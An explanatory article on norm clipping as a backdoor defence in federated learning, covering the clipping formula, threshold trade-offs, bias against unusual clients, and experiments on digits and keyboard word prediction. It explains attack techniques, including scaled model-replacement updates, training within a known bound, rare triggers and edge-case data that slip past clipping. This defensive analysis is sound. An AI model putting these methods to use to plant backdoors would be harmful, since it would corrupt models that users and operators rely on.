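# Norm Clipping Against Backdoors in Federated Learning: Clean Accuracy, Backdoor Suppression and the Choice of Threshold

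## Federated learning, backdoors and norm clipping

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called its update. The server combines the updates into a new version of the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private to collect. By 2019, Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019).

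The server in federated learning has no access to the clients' data, so it cannot check what they trained on. An attacker who controls a few clients can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden wrong response to inputs the attacker chooses. Norm clipping, one of the simplest defences, sets a maximum size for each update and shrinks any update that exceeds it. The maximum is hard to choose because a low one also restricts honest clients, a high one lets the backdoor in, and the server normally has no information about whether an attack is under way or what kind it is.

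### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, typically 500 to 10,000 of them for a model trained on phones. In each round the server picks a random sample of clients and sends them the current model. Each client runs some steps of ordinary training on its own data and returns the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received. The server averages these differences and adds the average to the shared model. If $w_t$ stands for the model's parameters at round $t$ (a very long list of numbers), $\Delta_k$ for the update from client $k$, and $m$ for the number of clients in the round, then

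$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Delta_k$$

McMahan and colleagues weighted each client in proportion to its number of training examples. Work on backdoors often uses equal weights instead, so that a malicious client cannot gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset, as Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *BackFed*, a benchmark suite for attacks and defences. Many versions also multiply the average by a server learning rate, which is 1 in the formula above.

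Clients' data usually differ. People write the same word with different slants and stroke widths, parked cars are covered in snow in some places and not in others, and some users produce far more data than the rest. Researchers call such data non-IID, or heterogeneous. They make honest updates differ in both direction and size, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) argue in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that the server should accept such updates, because federated learning is meant to learn from unusual clients.

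Researchers often simulate this variety by splitting a standard image dataset unevenly among clients. The Dirichlet parameter α controls the split, with lower values making it more uneven. Dao and colleagues found values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in different papers, which is one reason a clipping bound that worked in one paper may not work in another.

### What a backdoor is

Suppose an attacker wants every phone's keyboard to suggest one particular restaurant as the next word after its owner types "my favorite restaurant is". That phrase is the trigger, and the restaurant's name is the target answer. The keyboard behaves as before on every other sentence, so users have little reason to suspect anything. The example comes from *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), the paper that made norm clipping a standard defence to test.

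With images, the trigger may be a small patch that the attacker pastes into a picture or something already in the scene. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, for example, trained models to label green cars as birds. They call this kind of trigger semantic. The attacker doesn't need to alter the image when the model is in use, because an ordinary photograph of a green car activates the backdoor.

An untargeted attack aims to ruin the model's overall accuracy, and ordinary testing shows the damage. As Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hammer and Anvil*, a backdoor attacker needs the model to keep performing well, because nobody deploys a model that has visibly failed and the attacker could not exploit it. The two kinds of attack can overlap, since a backdoor whose trigger appeared in every input would amount to an untargeted attack.

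### Why averaging alone does not protect the model

Averaging by itself gives some protection against backdoors. If one of 30 clients is malicious, its update has a weight of only one thirtieth in the average, and the other 29 updates move the model in other directions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a simple attack in which a client trains on backdoored examples and submits the result unmodified. Averaging cancelled most of the client's contribution, and the rest quickly disappeared from the shared model.

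The attacker can undo the averaging with one multiplication. Let $w^*$ be a model that the attacker has trained to contain the backdoor while still doing its ordinary job. The change the attacker wants is $w^* - w_t$. In a round of 30 equally weighted clients, it sends 30 times that change, and the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{30}\Big[30\,(w^* - w_t) + \sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_k\Big] = w^* + \frac{1}{30}\sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_k$$

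The old model has dropped out, leaving the attacker's model plus a small contribution from the honest clients. Late in training, that contribution is close to zero because the model has little left to learn and the honest updates largely cancel one another. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who introduced this scaled attack, call the result model replacement.

In their experiments, a single malicious client using a scaling factor of 100 in one round raised the model's accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without affecting its accuracy on the main task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker could reach 50% backdoor accuracy by controlling 8 of them, while one who only poisoned training data needed 400. The attacker does not have to know how many clients there are. It can raise the factor from round to round and test each new shared model for the backdoor, and factors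 well below 100 still worked. Timing matters more, because honest updates very early in training were still large enough to overwrite a backdoor quickly. Backdoors planted near the end of training tended to last.

### The clipping formula

A scaled attack leaves a visible mark, which is its size. The norm of an update, written $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, is its length as a vector: square every entry, add the squares, take the square root. Multiplying an update by 30 multiplies its norm by 30. Norm clipping sets a clipping bound $M$ and replaces each update by

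$$\text{clip}(\Delta) = \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta\rVert / M)}$$

In a toy model with two parameters, the update (7.2, 9.6) has norm 12. With $M = 3$ the divisor is max(1, 12/3) = 4, so the update becomes (1.8, 2.4), which has norm 3 and the same direction. For an update of norm 2 the divisor is max(1, 2/3) = 1, so clipping leaves it unchanged.

In a round of 30 clients, an update of norm 12 would move the shared model by 12/30, or 0.4. Clipping it to a threshold of $M = 3$ reduces the movement to 0.1. If the update was a scaled attack, the attacker has covered a quarter of the intended distance and would need at least three more such rounds to cover the rest, while honest clients pull the model back. No single client can move the model further than $M/30$ in one round, whatever scaling factor the attacker picks.

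A server could instead reject any update whose norm exceeds $M$. This is harsher on a careless attacker, because the server discards the oversized update, whereas clipping scales it down to norm $M$ and still uses it. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who knows $M$ and never exceeds it, so both rules leave the malicious update unaltered and are equivalent against the attack. The rules still differ for honest clients, whose updates may be long because their data are unusual. Rejection discards everything such a client learned, while clipping keeps the update's direction and shortens the step, which slows learning somewhat.

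An attacker who knows the bound can meet it in two ways. The first is to train freely and then rescale the finished update to fit, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a study of poisoning attacks on production systems, does much the same, scaling the attacker's update to a norm of exactly the threshold. The second is to apply the limit during training. In Sun and colleagues' attack, the attacker repeatedly trains for a while and then pulls its model back to within $M/30$ of the shared one (for 30 equal clients), so that the update still fits after multiplication by 30. This method searches for a backdoor that works at small size, whereas simple rescaling shrinks a large one and may not preserve enough of it.

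Norm clipping seems to contain untargeted attacks more easily than backdoors. In the experiments in *RoFL* (2021), untargeted attacks needed a much looser bound than backdoors to become effective, so the choice of bound matters most for backdoors.

### Two measures and the curve between them

Researchers judge a defence by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. The backdoor success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's target answer. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of backdoor attacks that several clients carry out together, count only inputs whose correct answer is something else:

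$$\text{success rate} = \Pr\big[f(x \text{ with trigger}) = y^* \,\big|\, y \neq y^*\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ the correct answer for input $x$, and $y^*$ the target. Without the condition, correct answers on inputs that already belong to the target class would count as backdoor successes. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested an older pixel-pattern attack that failed completely, its measured success was still 10%, because a tenth of the images were of birds, the target class.

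The measured success rate also depends on which trigger is tested and when. Lian and colleagues studied attacks in which each malicious client trains on one piece of a larger trigger. In the resulting models, the most effective single piece succeeded at a median of 86% of the whole trigger's rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. Testing only the whole trigger therefore misses several working backdoors. Timing makes a smaller difference. Dao and colleagues tested one fixed-pattern attack on a norm-clipping server and measured an average success rate of 48.9% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, with a peak of 59.4%.

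Each clipping bound $M$ yields a clean accuracy and a backdoor success rate. At $M = 0$ no update has any effect, so the model learns neither its task nor the backdoor. At a very large $M$ the server uses plain averaging. Varying $M$ between these extremes traces a curve, and choosing a bound means choosing a point on it. A low backdoor success rate is therefore not enough to show that a defense is good, since, as Fenaux and colleagues note, a server can always remove a backdoor by randomly resetting the model's parameters.

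*PVBRF-ID* (2026), which describes an intrusion detector for oilfield networks, plots such a curve, but it varies the random noise added after clipping and keeps the clipping bound fixed. Its clean score is macro-F1, an average over classes that balances missed cases against false alarms, and was 0.708 in the baseline.

| Noise multiplier | Backdoor success rate | Clean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 0.689 |
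| 1 | 15.0% | 0.680 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.615 |

Increasing the value from 0.5 to 1 reduced backdoor success by 26 percentage points and the clean score by 0.009. Increasing it from 1 to 2 reduced backdoor success by about 6 more points and the clean score by another 0.065. Someone who could see the whole table would probably choose 1, though about one in seven triggered attacks would still be classified as normal traffic.

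The curve depends on the attack and the system. In the same detector, clipping alone cut a backdoor's success rate to about 5% when the malicious update was scaled up threefold, but left it at 99% when the update was unscaled. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that bounds low enough, and noise high enough, to stop their attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task, but Sun and colleagues, working with handwritten digits, found an effective bound that barely reduced accuracy.

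### What the attacker and the server know

The two sides choose their moves with very different information. The table gives the usual assumptions.

| | Attacker | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and target answer | Chooses them | Does not know them |
| Time of the attack | Decides whether to act when the server samples one of its clients | Does not know it |
| Number of malicious clients | Knows it | Does not know it |
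| Clipping bound | Sometimes knows it | Sets it |
| Honest updates | Usually cannot see them | Sees them, unless encryption hides them |
| Clean accuracy | Can test it on its own data | Can estimate it |
| Backdoor success rate | Can test it | Cannot measure it |

Papers disagree most about how much the attacker knows about the defence. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the server's rule for combining updates. Fenaux and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the rule, the settings and every honest update before sending its own. They reason, as cryptographers do, that a defence that withstands this attacker will also withstand weaker ones. The pessimistic assumption is often realistic for the clipping bound. In the version of federated learning that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, the server sends the bound to every participant.

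Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, consider it realistic that the server does not know the number of malicious clients, their method, the trigger, the target answer, the share of poisoned data or how heterogeneous the honest clients' data are. This heterogeneity matters even when there is no attack, since it affects the size of honest updates.

The server may also have no data to test on. *XMAM* (2022), which proposes a way to detect malicious updates, assumes that the server has no dataset. Dao and colleagues assume the same, and regard clean data at the server as contrary to the privacy that federated learning promises. Fenaux and colleagues allow the server a small benign dataset, 1% to 4% of the total training data, and observe that a server with much more could train the model alone. Li and colleagues also allow a little trusted data, usually called root data,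 and use generative models to produce more.

A server without data can estimate clean accuracy by sending the model to clients that took no part in training and asking for their test results. It cannot measure the backdoor's success rate this way, because that requires inputs that carry the trigger, and the server does not know the trigger. It can invent triggers and test those, as Li and colleagues do in simulation, but the result then describes only the invented triggers. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that accuracy figures, whether for the whole model or for each client, do not reveal a backdoor either. The same survey left open how to choose the bound from the size and design of the model and the fraction of malicious devices, and the server does not know that fraction.

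## Why one bound slows honest learning as well as the attack

A low clipping bound restricts honest clients as well as the attacker. How much it restricts each depends on how the bound compares with the norms of the honest updates.

### How far each side can move the model

Suppose a round has $n$ equally weighted clients and an attacker controls $k$ of them. One clipped update can move the model by at most $M/n$, which was 0.1 in the earlier example with 30 clients and a bound of 3. If the attacker points all its updates in the same direction, their lengths add up, and the limit for one round becomes

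$$k \cdot \frac{M}{n} = \frac{kM}{n}$$

With three malicious clients in that example, the limit is 0.3. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) use this argument to explain why clipping works in the ideal case. If every honest update is shorter than the bound, clipping changes none of them, and the malicious clients can shift the average by at most their fraction of the clients times $M$.

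The bound limits honest learning in the same way. If no update is longer than $M$, their average is no longer than $M$ either, so a model that has to travel a distance $D$ to learn its task needs at least $D/M$ rounds. For a distance of 60, that is 20 rounds at a bound of 3 and 120 at a bound of 0.5. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) gives the corresponding limit for ordinary training on one machine, where the learning rate also multiplies each step. Federated training usually takes much longer than the minimum because honest clients' updates point in different directions. If 30 clients send updates of norm $M$ at right angles to one another, their average has length $M/\sqrt{30}$, or about $0.18M$.

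The two limits can be compared directly. If the backdoor requires moving the model a distance $B$, and honest clients do nothing to oppose it, the attacker needs at least $Bn/(kM)$ rounds. Dividing by the honest minimum gives

$$\frac{Bn/(kM)}{D/M} = \frac{B}{D}\cdot\frac{n}{k}$$

and $M$ has dropped out. With $B = 2$, $D = 60$, one attacker among 30 clients and a bound of 3, both minimums are 20 rounds. Halving the bound raises both to 40.

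This comparison is too pessimistic when honest updates are shorter than the bound, because lowering the bound then slows only the attacker. Sun and colleagues tested bounds of 3, 5 and 10 on a task where 90% of honest updates had norms below 2 in most rounds, so even the lowest bound left nearly all honest updates unchanged.

### Small pushes add up over rounds

Clipping limits how far an attacker can move the model in each round, but the total can keep growing over many rounds. An attacker present in $T$ rounds can move the model by up to $TkM/n$. At 0.1 per round, that is 10 after 100 rounds. Honest updates also move the model a little along the backdoor's direction, but if the clients' data are unrelated to the backdoor, these movements go both ways and partly cancel. A hundred movements of 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1.

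Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. They consider any rule that would give the same result if the clients swapped identities from round to round, which includes every rule that uses only the current round's updates. Clipping to a fixed bound and averaging is one such rule. For any such rule, given enough clients, there is a training problem on which the attacker keeps the error above a floor proportional to

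$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\delta$ is the malicious fraction of clients, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the honest gradients and $\mu$ a measure of how sharply the loss curves. The attacker hides a small, consistent push within the ordinary noise. As a remedy, the authors have each client send a running average of its recent gradients. Random noise shrinks in such an average and a consistent push doesn't, so the push becomes easier to detect. Their theorem concerns attacks on overall accuracy with identically distributed data, and they treat backdoors as a separate problem. It supports the point about accumulation without giving the speed at which a backdoor grows.

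Honest clients' training also counters a backdoor. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack, and training on those examples moves the model back towards the correct labels. Honest updates continue to counter the backdoor after the attacker leaves. As Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Neurotoxin*, they then tend to overwrite it wherever it uses the same parameters as the ordinary task.

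In a toy model of how this resistance interacts with the bound, let $x$ be the distance that the model has moved towards the backdoor. Suppose that honest updates undo 5% of $x$ each round and that the attacker, under a bound of 3, adds 0.1. The distance stops growing when 5% of $x$ equals 0.1, at $x = 2$. If the backdoor starts to work at a distance of 3, this attacker never succeeds, however long it stays. Raising the bound to 5 lets the attacker add 0.17 each round, which increases the final distance to 3.3, far enough for the backdoor to work.

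If no honest client holds relevant examples, the 5% falls to nearly zero and a bound only delays the attack. The experiments in *RoFL* are consistent with this. Suitable bounds stopped a persistent attacker who targeted common inputs, where "the benign clients dominate the aggregation", but had limited effect when the attacker targeted inputs that few honest clients hold.

### Where tightening stops helping

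Lowering the bound reduces the attacker's share of the total update norm only until the bound reaches the norms of the honest updates. Suppose 29 honest clients send updates of norm 1.5 and one attacker always sends the largest update the bound allows. The last column of the table gives the attacker's share of the sum of all 30 norms.

| Bound $M$ | Attacker's largest movement of the model | Norm of each honest update after clipping | Attacker's share |
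|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 18.7% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 10.3% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 6.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.5 | 3.3% |

Going from 10 to 1.5 costs the honest clients nothing and cuts the attacker's share by more than four fifths. Below 1.5 the server clips everyone. All 30 updates then have norm $M$, and the attacker's share is

$$\frac{kM}{nM} = \frac{k}{n}$$

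or one thirtieth, however small $M$ becomes. The attacker's push keeps shrinking, but so do the honest updates that would have countered it. In practice the turning point is less sharp, because honest norms differ between clients and also shrink during training.

Once the server clips every update, a smaller bound $M$ acts like a smaller learning rate. Each clipped update is $M$ times a vector of length 1, so halving $M$ halves the step and leaves its direction unchanged. Koloskova and colleagues saw this in experiments with small bounds, where the training curves depended on the product of the bound and the learning rate. The server could double its learning rate to recover the lost speed, but that would also double the attacker's push and cancel the effect of the tighter bound.

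### How clipping moves the point where training settles

Clipping slows training, and when honest updates differ in norm, it can also change the model that training ends with. The server can make up for the slowdown by running more rounds, but this doesn't correct the change in the final model.

Take a model with one parameter and ten honest clients. Nine of them pull the parameter by +1 and the tenth pulls it by −9. The mean is 0, so without clipping the model stays where it is. With a bound of 1, the −9 becomes −1 and the mean becomes

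$$\frac{9 \times 1 - 1}{10} = +0.8$$

The model now moves away from the point that is best for the ten clients on average, although nobody has attacked it.

To find where the parameter settles, suppose each client pulls it towards a target with a strength equal to the remaining distance. Nine clients have targets at 1 and the tenth has a target at −9, which gives the pulls above when the parameter is 0. With a bound of 1, the parameter settles at 8/9, or about 0.89, where the nine clients' pulls of 1/9 each balance the tenth client's clipped pull of −1. For any bound $M$ up to 9, it settles at $1 - M/9$, so a bound of 3 gives 0.67 and a bound of 9 gives the correct answer, 0. As the bound approaches zero, the settling point approaches 1.

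The mean of the ten targets is 0 and their median is 1, so tightening the bound moves the result from the mean towards the median. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe this mathematically in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*. For a model with one parameter, clipping is equivalent to replacing each client's loss with a Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. Statisticians use the Huber loss because it limits the influence of outliers, and it restrains an honest client at −9 exactly as much as a malicious one.

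Clipping therefore harms the honest client with unusual data. In the example, clipping to 1 moves the model closer to the nine similar clients, from a distance of 1 to 0.11, and further from the tenth, from 9 to 9.89. Real training tends to produce the same pattern, because once a model fits the common data well, most clients send small updates and those whose data it fits badly send large ones. Koloskova and colleagues cite earlier experiments on private training in which underrepresented classes had larger gradients, so clipping is a matter of fairness as well as accuracy.

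When a model has more than one parameter, clipping can also change the direction of the average update. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) points out that clipping preserves the direction of each update but can alter that of their sum, because each client clips without seeing what the others send. Suppose two clients have updates (4, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (2, 0.5), which points mostly along the first parameter. Clipping to a bound of 1 makes the average (0.5, 0.5), which points equally along both.

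Clipping can also stall training. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives an example with two targets, −3 and 3, and a clipping bound of 1. The best value is 0, but anywhere between −2 and 2 the two gradients are clipped to +1 and −1 and cancel, so a model that starts at 2 stays there.

Clipping can also improve the result. Zhang and colleagues construct a problem with three clients whose best common value is 0. When each client takes one training step per round, a clipping bound of 1 moves the value that training settles on from 0 to 1/2. When each client instead trains all the way to its own best value, plain averaging settles at 13/9, and the same bound reduces this to 2/3. Training for many local steps introduces its own bias, which clipping reduces in this example.

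### When the bias is small

Most of the theory of clipping comes from work on differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person. Private training clips updates and then adds random noise. The theorems assume that every client is honest, so they describe how much clipping harms training, but not how well it works as a defence.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the standard federated algorithm with clipped updates. They assume that each client's loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually, and that every gradient has a norm below some constant $G$. They also assume limits on the random variation within each client and on how far any client's gradient lies from the average. Let $\alpha_i$ be the factor by which clipping multiplies client $i$'s update, so that 1 means no change. Let $\tilde\alpha_i$ be the factor for that client's expected update and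 $\bar\alpha$ the mean of the $\tilde\alpha_i$ over all clients. The main term that clipping adds to the error is then proportional to

$$G^2 \times \text{average of } \big(|\alpha_i - \tilde\alpha_i| + |\tilde\alpha_i - \bar\alpha|\big)$$

over clients and rounds. The difference $|\alpha_i - \tilde\alpha_i|$ comes from random variation in a client's own training, and it disappears if the client uses all its data at every step. The difference $|\tilde\alpha_i - \bar\alpha|$ comes from clients whose updates have different norms, and the authors call it unavoidable. It is zero when all expected updates have the same norm, even if the server clips them heavily.

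At the starting point of the ten-client example, nine clipping factors are 1 and one is 1/9, so the average difference is 0.16. If five clients had pulled by +9 and five by −9, every factor would have been 1/9 and the average difference would have been zero.

The bias therefore depends on how similar the honest norms are, which both the data and the model affect. In the experiments, accuracy fell more when the data were heterogeneous and the norms less uniform. On one set of photographs, clipping at half the average norm reduced accuracy by 7.3% for AlexNet, an older network, and by 1.55% for the more modern ResNet-18.

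This theorem's main weakness is that it assumes bounded gradients. Shulgin, Malinovsky and colleagues (2025), in *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL*, object that earlier proofs use this assumption to avoid the effects of clipping. If no gradient can exceed $G$, a server can in principle set the clipping bound high enough that it never clips. Even the simple pulls in the example violate the assumption, since they grow without limit as the parameter moves away from its target.

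Koloskova and colleagues dropped it. They studied training on one machine and allowed the gradient to change faster where it is larger. They assume only that the noise in each gradient has an average squared size of at most $\sigma^2$. If the machine computes the exact gradient of the whole loss and clips that, training still reaches the right kind of point and only takes longer. If it clips noisy gradients, training can stop where the true gradient still has a norm of about

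$$\min\left(\sigma,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{M}\right)$$

up to constant factors. The authors prove that this is both the worst that can happen and unavoidable in some problems. With $\sigma = 2$, the expression is 2 at a bound of 1, 0.4 at a bound of 10 and 0.1 at a bound of 40.

In federated learning, differences between clients act like this noise. If each client takes one step per round, its update resembles one noisy gradient, and $\sigma$ includes how much the clients disagree. The bias therefore remains even when every client computes an exact gradient, because the server clips each client's gradient before averaging. Islamov, Horváth and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates*, using the example with targets at −3 and 3.

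The bias disappears if the noise has a firm maximum and the bound is high enough that the server clips nothing near the best point, as with a bound of 9 in the ten-client example. It also disappears if the noise is symmetric, because the parts clipped on either side cancel. Chen and colleagues prove that symmetric noise keeps the average clipped gradient aligned with the true one even when the server clips almost everything, but training is certain to progress only if the noise is sometimes smaller than a quarter of the bound. With targets at −3 and 3, the noise is symmetric but always has size 3, which is why training can stall.

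On two real datasets, Chen and colleagues found that gradients from single examples soon became nearly symmetric during training. But a federation with a small group of unusual clients is more like the nine-against-one case, and it may have no opposing group to balance them.

Adding a robust aggregation rule, such as the median, after clipping doesn't remove the bias either. Such rules usually guarantee that their error is at most some multiple of the variance among honest updates. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that this guarantee no longer holds if updates are first clipped to any fixed bound. For example, if all honest clients send the same update of norm 5, the variance is zero, so the rule should return that update exactly. After clipping to 2, it returns an update of norm 2 instead.

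Newer methods remove the bias through error feedback, which keeps track of what clipping has cut off. The server keeps a record of each client's gradient, and the client sends only the clipped difference between its current gradient and that record. Over many rounds the record approaches the client's gradient, the differences fall below the bound, and clipping stops. Islamov and colleagues show that the basic version can fail when gradients are noisy, and they add two kinds of running average to stabilise it. Their proof assumes smooth losses and noise in which extreme values are very rare, but it allows any degree of heterogeneity and needs no limit on gradients. Shulgin and colleagues extend error feedback to clients that take several local steps and participate only in some rounds, assuming smooth losses that cannot fall below some minimum. They replace clipping with a smoother operation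 that divides an update by its norm plus a constant.

Error feedback is risky as a defence against backdoors because it also helps the attacker. A malicious client can send a difference of norm $M$ in the same direction every round, and the server adds each one to that client's record. After $t$ rounds the record can have norm $tM$, so $k$ such clients can move the model by up to $tkM/n$ instead of $kM/n$ in a single round, before any learning rate is applied.

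## A fixed bound on handwritten digits

Norm clipping is regarded as a practical defence largely because of a 2019 experiment on handwritten digits, in which Sun and colleagues stopped a backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. A year earlier, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that clipping reduced accuracy too much on next-word prediction. With milder clipping, their backdoor kept working if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round.

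### The experiment

Sun and colleagues used EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that records who wrote each one. Their data covered 3,383 writers with roughly 100 images each. They made every writer a client, so the data differ between clients as they would in real use. In each round the server picked 30 clients, and each client trained a small image-recognition network for five passes over its own digits.

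The attacker chose some of the writers as targets and tried to make the model read their 7s as 1s. It did not need to change how the model read other people's 7s. The attacker did not alter any image, so the trigger was the target's handwriting. With 30 targets, it had about 300 mislabelled images to train on. It also had a sample of correctly labelled digits, which kept its model accurate on the main task. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may find such a sample hard to obtain.

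The attacker knew the clipping bound and trained within it. The defence had an advantage too, because honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers. Earlier experiments, including those of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, had not allowed honest clients to hold such examples.

If 3.3% of clients are malicious, a round of 30 contains one attacker on average. Under random sampling, over a third of rounds would contain none and about a quarter would contain two or more. Sun and colleagues compared random sampling with a fixed schedule that puts exactly one attacker in every round. The fixed schedule worked slightly better for the attacker and made the effect of each attack easier to see, so they used it for most of their tests.

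### Bounds of 3, 5 and 10

With one attacker in every round, Sun and colleagues compared clipping bounds of 3, 5 and 10. A bound of 5 did not stop the attack, but a bound of 3 did, with almost no effect on clean accuracy.

The paper presents these results as curves. According to Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, a bound of 3 reduced backdoor success from 89% to 5%. They also ran a close copy of the experiment, with 2,400 clients, 24 per round, and a different backdoor, in which the attacker turned one corner pixel from black to white and labelled the image 0.

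| Defence | Backdoor success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Bound of 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Bound of 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Bound of 5 plus a little noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Full differential privacy, applied by the server (ε = 3) | 6% | 78% |

The copy shows that a bound of 3 can also stop a backdoor with a different trigger. It is weaker evidence that 3 is a good bound elsewhere, because both experiments used the same kind of images, similar networks and the same local training settings, all of which affect the norms of honest updates.

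### Why the bound was easy to choose

In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. The attacker needed a bound somewhere above 3 to succeed, so any bound between 2 and 3 would probably have stopped the attack while shortening at most about a tenth of honest updates. Sun and colleagues therefore did not need to find an exact value.

That remaining tenth may come from people with unusual handwriting, and an average over all writers would barely show any harm to them.

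A server can estimate the lower end of the safe range from the norms of honest updates, but the upper end depends on the attack. Sun and colleagues found the upper end by running the attack and testing the model on the targeted writers' 7s, which a real server cannot do. A bound of 5 would have looked as good as 3 if they had measured only the honest norms and the clean accuracy.

The upper end also changes from one backdoor to another. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the norm of the scaled update that an attacker needs to make a keyboard complete "pasta from Astoria is" with a chosen word. The norm was 53.3 for "delicious" and 89.5 for the rarer word "palatable". When they kept "delicious" but replaced "is" with "tastes", which made the trigger rarer, the norm fell to 26.7. Small changes to one sentence altered the required norm more than threefold. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) describes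 an attack that used unusual 7s from old Swedish church records to get past clipping on almost the same digit task as Sun and colleagues'.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a stronger attack than the one they tested could directly construct the most harmful update the bound allows, instead of training a small backdoor and scaling it up. An attacker who expects to take part in several rounds could also plan its updates across them. Either improvement could lower the bound at which a backdoor begins to work.

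### The number of attackers and targets

Sun and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients, both with no clipping and with a bound of 10. An attacker appeared in every round when the share was 3.3% and in one round out of ten when it was 0.33%. The attack became much less effective as the share fell below 1%, which is about 34 writers in this dataset but would be 100,000 devices in a system with ten million phones, a size Sun and colleagues consider realistic. They conclude that a successful attacker needs many clients.

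That conclusion depends on the task. In word prediction, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed to control only 0.01% of clients to reach 50% backdoor success. They explain that 94% of that model's parameters are embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and that a client updates only the embeddings of words in its own data. If the trigger contains rare words, few honest clients change the parameters that hold the backdoor. In the digit experiment, honest clients could hold correctly labeled examples of the attacked images, and all of them trained the same network on similar images.

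Sun and colleagues also varied the number of targeted writers, which they call the number of backdoor tasks. With the bound set to 10, they tried 10, 20, 30 and 50 targets and found that the attack became harder as the number grew. They argue that with more targets, a network of fixed size has to learn more exceptions without losing accuracy on ordinary digits, and that honest clients hold more correctly labelled examples that counter the backdoor.

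An attacker who targets only a few people therefore has an easier task. Sun and colleagues varied the number of targets only at a bound of 10, so their results do not show whether a bound of 3 would also stop an attack on one or two writers.

### Weak differential privacy

Sun and colleagues also tested clipping with added noise, a combination that comes from differential privacy. Formally, a training procedure is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one person's data and any set of results $A$,

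$$\Pr[\text{result from } D_1 \text{ is in } A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{result from } D_2 \text{ is in } A] + \delta$$

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. To protect whole clients, the server adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution) to the combined clipped updates. This noise hides much of what any one client contributed.

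Limiting each client's influence also limits the harm a malicious client can do, whatever its goal. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes this generality as the strength of differential privacy against poisoned data and the noise it adds to learning as its main weakness. The survey calls the digit experiment a "preliminary success".

Sun and colleagues used much less noise than privacy normally requires, just enough to hinder the attack, and called the method "weak" differential privacy. Naseri and colleagues explain that it offers little privacy in practice because each round reveals something new about the clients. Under the simplest accounting rule, the values of ε add up, so 300 rounds with an ε of 1 each have a total ε of 300. The corresponding factor of $e^{300}$ is too large to be a meaningful limit.

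Sun and colleagues added noise to a bound of 5, which was too loose to stop the attack alone, and found that the noise reduced the attack further without much loss of clean accuracy. When Naseri and colleagues repeated the experiment, the same combination cut backdoor success from 37% to 16%, while lowering the bound to 3 without any noise cut it to 7%.

Noise was less useful against many attackers. In another test by Naseri and colleagues, 50 of 100 clients were malicious and all of them took part in every round. A bound of 5 held backdoor success to about 47% and left clean accuracy at 91%. Adding noise lowered backdoor success by another 5 points but also cut clean accuracy by 7 points.

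Sun and colleagues are inconsistent about how much noise they added. In the text, the noise on each parameter has a variance of 0.025, but in the figure it is labelled σ = 0.025, and σ normally means standard deviation, the square root of the variance. A variance of 0.025 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.158, more than six times 0.025.

With a bound of 5 and 30 clients, the attacker can move the model by at most 0.17 per round. If the server adds the noise to the average update, the noise typically moves the model along the backdoor's direction by one standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.158, that distance is nearly the attacker's maximum; if it is 0.025, the distance is about a seventh of that maximum. The smaller value is more likely because it fits the usual meaning of σ and the small loss of accuracy.

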